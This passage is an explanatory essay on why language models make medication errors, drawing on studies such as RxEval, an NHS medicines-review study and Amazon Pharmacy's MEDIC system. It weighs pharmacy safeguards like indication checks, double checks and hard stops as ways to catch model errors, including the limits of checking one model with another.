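Normand and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines. They carefully separated how the model failed from why it failed, but inferred the reasons largely from its output.

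One patient was taking a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model classified this as a duplication and recommended stopping one of them. Normand and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of knowledge about British prescribing, which training text rarely explains. However, their prompt included the fact that doctors commonly use duplicate prescriptions to reach a dose that no single product provides. The model did not apply this fact, so more training text about British prescribing might not have helped.

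An experiment in RxEval provides better evidence about a cause. Chen and colleagues collected 137 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a drug to which the patient was allergic. When they repeated the patient's allergy list at the end of the prompt, the model no longer chose such a drug in 117 cases (85.4%). The repeated list added no new information, so the models had probably overlooked it the first time rather than failed to understand the allergy.

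However, repeating the list also signals that allergies matter, and the researchers did not test a general reminder without the list. A case counted as corrected if the model avoided the dangerous drugs, whether or not it chose the right ones. The experiment did not include GPT-5.4, so there is still no evidence about what caused the enoxaparin error in the coded table.

### Errors that are not associative

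A more serious objection is that many errors by recent models don't involve a substituted fact. RxEval contains 1,547 questions based on the records of 584 American hospital patients. Each question gives the patient's history and asks which of several drugs, with doses and routes, are appropriate at that moment. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set 48.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.1%, although the paper's text gives 46.1% as the best result.

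Chen and colleagues describe four errors by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two were oversights: GPT-5.4 ignored the heparin allergy, and Gemini chose a concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high. In the other two, the model failed to draw a conclusion. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear from the body, although a blood test suggested poor kidney function. Gemini chose labetalol to lower a patient's blood pressure without recognising that alcohol withdrawal had raised it.

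The oversights fit the omission class, but the magnesium error does not fit any class well, because the model did not swap one fact for another or leave out something the notes stated. Recording that no class fits would be better than widening "omission" to cover every failure of reasoning.

A familiar link could still have contributed to some of these errors. Labetalol is a common treatment for high blood pressure, much as enalapril is a common cause of a cough. But RxEval can't show that models favour such links, because its designers built them into the wrong options, and a model that guessed would also choose many of those options. To create them, the designers took the reasoning behind a correct prescription, removed or changed one step, and asked a model which drug would then make sense. For example, ignoring a penicillin allergy in a patient with pneumonia leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate.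 The four cases also don't show how common each kind of error is.

The NHS study does give counts. It found 178 failures in the reviews of 148 patients.

| Class of failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence despite uncertainty | 51 (29%) | Withholding methotrexate without asking a specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 (28%) | Restarting several heart drugs in a frail woman of 80 |
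| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 (17%) | Treating two ramipril tablets as a duplication |
| Factual error | 25 (14%) | Misidentifying Monomil XL |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 (13%) | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Only the 25 factual errors clearly belong in a taxonomy of substituted facts, and not all of them are associative. Eleven involved thresholds that contradicted British guidelines, and five were about what a medicine contains. The rest included treating creams as though they had the same risks as tablets, which is close to a subject error.

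Associations may have influenced more than the 14%, because a familiar guideline might also distract a model from a patient's circumstances. The figure is also specific to the set-up. The prompt required the model to recommend definite actions, which may have encouraged overconfidence, and the one clinician who judged the reviews could see the model's output from the start. That clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm, and that one, a recommendation to stop verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm.

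Omissions are the most common error in another kind of clinical writing, the ward-round record. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote these records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.31 errors per record, including 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications. Doctors averaged fewer errors overall (1.38) but about as many fabrications (0.28).

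The classes for subject, relation and object errors therefore suit short factual questions better than long records. For records, coders would need to divide omissions further, at least into facts stated in the notes and facts the model had to infer. Repeating part of the notes might correct the first kind, as repeating the allergy list did, but would be less likely to help with the second.

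## Which pharmacy safeguards carry over to models

Repeating a patient's allergy list at the end of a prompt is a reminder, and medication safety specialists rank reminders well below changes that make an error impossible. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) explains its current ranking in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* (January 2026).

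| Rank | Safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions, barriers, fail-safes, automation | Ordering software blocks any change to the route of vincristine, a cancer drug that can kill if it enters the spinal fluid |
| Medium | Standard procedures, second checks, warnings, checklists | Two members of staff independently check a high-risk medicine |
| Low | Rules, education, information, advice to be careful | Staff attend a briefing about a new medicine |

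The order comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. The article cites no trials that compare the levels. An older slide, ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies*, gives much the same order but adds punishment at the bottom, with "no value". Some of the best evidence for the order comes from outside medicine. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found strong evidence that engineering controls work better than other approaches, but only limited evidence for measures aimed at individuals.

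Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that such rankings suit healthcare. They used a similar scale to classify 42 safety measures from four British hospitals, and 35 fell into a category rated as weak. They object mainly that a ranking does not account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, for instance, training could help more than new equipment.

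The ranking may fit models even less well, because it is based on the assumption that people forget instructions and stop noticing warnings. But a program can put the same instruction in every prompt. The one-line caution about made-up medical terms and the repeated allergy list both corrected many errors, although neither made such errors impossible.

### Writing the purpose on the prescription

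Besides Tall Man lettering, ISMP suggests adding the purpose to prescriptions for drugs with easily confused names. If a prescription reads "hydralazine, for itching", a pharmacist can tell that something is wrong, because hydralazine lowers blood pressure; the doctor probably meant hydroxyzine.

Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, studied a version of this check at a Chicago hospital and its clinics. When a doctor ordered certain drugs for a patient with no matching condition on record, an alert offered possible diagnoses. The doctor could add one, ignore the alert or cancel the order. The researchers counted an error as intercepted if the doctor abandoned the order, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes, and had no plausible reason to order the first drug.

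The study found 176 such errors in 127,458 alerts, or about 1.4 per 1,000. Doctors had confused fluticasone with its nasal form in 100 of them, and hydralazine with hydroxyzine in two. Without the fluticasone errors, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000. The study could not count the errors that doctors failed to notice despite the alert, so it does not show what share of name confusions the check catches.

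Other systems start with the condition and then suggest a drug or dose. In *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (Garabedian, Wright and colleagues, 2019), 32 clinicians wrote orders for invented patients. Errors occurred in 5.5% of orders with the prototype and 29.7% with the commercial systems. A London simulation had similar results in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), with errors in 6.6% of orders with the tool and 28.3% without it.

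Catching confused names probably contributed little to these improvements. Garabedian and colleagues recorded only four look-alike or sound-alike errors in 256 orders, too few to show a difference between the systems. Their prototype also suggested doses and took account of allergies, and the London tool calculated doses.

For a model, the equivalent would be a program that checks whether each recommended drug's official label lists the condition it is recommended for. No known study has tested this on a model's answers. The table shows the errors such a program should catch.

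| Model's recommendation | Is the condition among the drug's uses? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine for itching | No | Catches a confused name |
| Ciprofloxacin for myasthenia gravis | No | Catches a wrong-relation error |
| Paroxetine for depression, when the doctor chose fluoxetine | Yes | Misses a confused name |
| Enoxaparin for a blood clot in a patient with a heparin allergy | Yes | Misses the allergy |

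The program would have to search only the label's section on uses. The ciprofloxacin label mentions "myasthenia gravis" in a warning, so a program that searched the whole text would approve the dangerous recommendation.

The condition should also come from the patient's record. If the model supplies both the drug and the condition, a single false association could produce a pair that looks consistent. But the record may be incomplete. *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* points out that doctors sometimes start treatment before they have a definite diagnosis. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found that prescribing systems that include the condition mostly made prescribing more appropriate but did less to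 make the recorded conditions accurate.

### A second check

Hospitals often require two people to check a high-risk medicine, but the evidence that this reduces errors is weak. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single check, which is 29% fewer errors but a difference of less than one per 1,000. A later systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double checks lower error rates. Most of the studies in the review did not establish whether the two checks were independent.

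In practice, double checks are rarely independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Usually, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, one nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on earlier shifts.

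A model that criticises its own answer, as in Krifors and colleagues' system for classifying incident reports, is also primed by the answer it is checking. Giving a second model only the original question removes this priming, but the two models may still make the same errors because they learned from similar text.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the effect. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

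share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and the model checking it accepts 10%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 50. The table shows how many of those the checker would catch.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both models accept | Errors the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
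| 0.25 | 21 | 29 of 50 (57%) |
| 0.50 | 38 | 12 of 50 (25%) |
| 0.69 (the maximum at these rates) | 50 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.25, a realistic value for language models, makes the number of missed errors about four times as high as it would be with independent models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same claims. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the average correlation was 0.25, and pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The models did not see each other's answers, so priming cannot explain the correlation.

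Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the errors they shared in tests of classifiers that judged each claim from a model's hidden states. Using different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under the formula, shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate checker can reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

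Asking more models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, random guesses among them would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because users may not know beforehand which model is best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

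None of these studies measured how correlated models' errors about drugs are, but any two models trained on ordinary text could share errors because that text emphasizes what drugs treat.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check misses the error. In their worked example, two models both accept 10 false claims, and the check exposes only the six cases where they also accept the opposite.

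A stable associative error could easily be consistent in this way. If a model answers yes when asked whether ciprofloxacin is safe in myasthenia gravis and no when asked whether it is unsafe, asking both questions does not expose the error. The drug's label would be a better second check than another model, because its warnings do not depend on which words often appear together in training text.

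### Hard limits

A hard limit blocks an action until a condition is met, whereas an alert leaves the decision to the user. Pharmacy Times (2007) gives the example of a till that cannot ring up a prescription until a pharmacist has verified it.

Alerts are easier to ignore. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* describes a system that warned staff about similar names with a pop-up, which staff could dismiss with a single click. Of the users who had noticed these alerts, 8.8% said an alert had prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy.

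Hard limits can also cause errors. *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) describes Australian software that ends antibiotic orders after five days by default, to encourage doctors to review them. If nobody reviews the order, a patient who needs a longer course could miss doses.

MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy used to prepare directions for patients, is a tested model system with a comparable safeguard. Pais, Liu and colleagues designed it so that the language model only extracts information and never writes the directions (*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, 2024). The table follows an invented prescription through the system.

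| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| The prescription arrives | "1 tab po daily for pain" |
| Fixed rules standardise the wording | "1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain" |
| The model labels the parts | Dose: 1 tablet. Route: by mouth. Frequency: once daily. Extra information: for pain. |
| A drug catalogue supplies the missing verb, and fixed rules put the parts in order | "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain" |

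The model is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 directions that specialists had labelled and 10,000 artificial ones made by recombining their parts. On another 10,000 artificial directions, it mislabelled six of 160,484 parts. These test directions came from the same patterns as the training examples, so real prescriptions are probably harder.

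MEDIC then applies five rules. If a direction breaks any of them, the system makes no suggestion and a technician has to write the direction.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| A part has more than one value | One tablet in the morning and two before bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, and the drug requires one | "Two drops in each eye daily", with no verb in the catalogue |
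| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose for a tablet or capsule | "Take by mouth once daily" |

Reviewers checked suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and counted errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used the suggestion. MEDIC made no suggestion for roughly 20% of the prescriptions. The table compares MEDIC with T5, an older model that the researchers trained on 1.5 million directions. A ratio above 1 means T5 made more of these errors.

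| Prescriptions | T5's errors relative to MEDIC's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 1.51 | 1.03 to 2.31 |
| Only those for which MEDIC made a suggestion | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.92 |

T5 was therefore more accurate on the prescriptions that MEDIC handled. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it stopped on difficult prescriptions, while T5 continued, often with misleadingly high confidence. Stops counted as error-free in this comparison, but the technician who then writes the direction could also make a mistake. Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC even with ten examples in its prompt.

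Amazon Pharmacy then used MEDIC in place of its existing software, and near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A summary with the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website, gives the reduction as 3%. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the original paper gives 33% in its abstract, results and discussion. *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025) also reports about 33%.

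This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. The near-miss count also includes only errors that pharmacists caught. If they checked directions less carefully because they trusted MEDIC, the count would fall even if just as many errors reached patients. The study provides no evidence that this happened, but it did not measure errors that reached patients.

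The 33% is also the effect of the whole system, including a second function that compares what a technician types with the original prescription. That function flagged 95.1% of the errors in a test on 795 past near misses. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that it performed differently in daily use, where they could not easily measure its accuracy.

MEDIC's rules would not catch every plausible error. Taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly can be fatal, but a direction with that mistake would still have every required part, so MEDIC would stop only if the catalogue included the right frequency for the drug. The system's main protection against associative errors is that the model copies from a prescription instead of recalling facts. A model asked "Who should avoid ciprofloxacin?" has nothing to copy from unless someone gives it the label.

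### Matching the safeguard to the cause

Liberati and colleagues' point about fit applies to models as well, because the same wrong answer can have causes that respond to different safeguards.

| Cause of the error | Likely to help | Unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | A reliable source | More time to reason |
| The model stored the fact but did not recall it | Reasoning or a source | Further training on the same fact |
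| A false association produces the same answer every time | A check against a source outside the model | Repeating the question or asking a similar model |
| The model overlooked a fact in the prompt | Repeating that fact | General information about the drug |

The evidence for the first two rows is fairly direct. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning often helped models recall facts they had stored but rarely helped with facts they hadn't stored. Pais and colleagues found that adding catalogue information to the prompt improved directions by Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, though they still failed on a more complex example. The official label is a natural source for questions about who must avoid a drug.

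For stable associative errors, it would be safer to have a separate program compare the finished answer with the label, though this recommendation is more of an inference. Refusal training worked poorly on associated hallucinations, and comparing repeated answers cannot expose a stable error. Putting the label in the prompt may not be enough either, since a model can repeat a familiar association instead of using what the prompt states.

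A developer usually cannot tell which cause produced an answer while a patient is waiting for it, but they can test a sample of wrong answers in advance, first with reasoning and then with the label in the prompt. If reasoning corrects most of them, it may be enough for low-risk questions. If an error could cause severe harm, the program should check every answer, whatever the suspected cause.

For ciprofloxacin, the program would look for the model's answer in the label's contraindications and warnings. It would block "people with a urinary tract infection", which the label lists only as a use. It might also block "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", because the label uses the broader name "myasthenia gravis", so a pharmacist should review blocked answers before anyone discards them.
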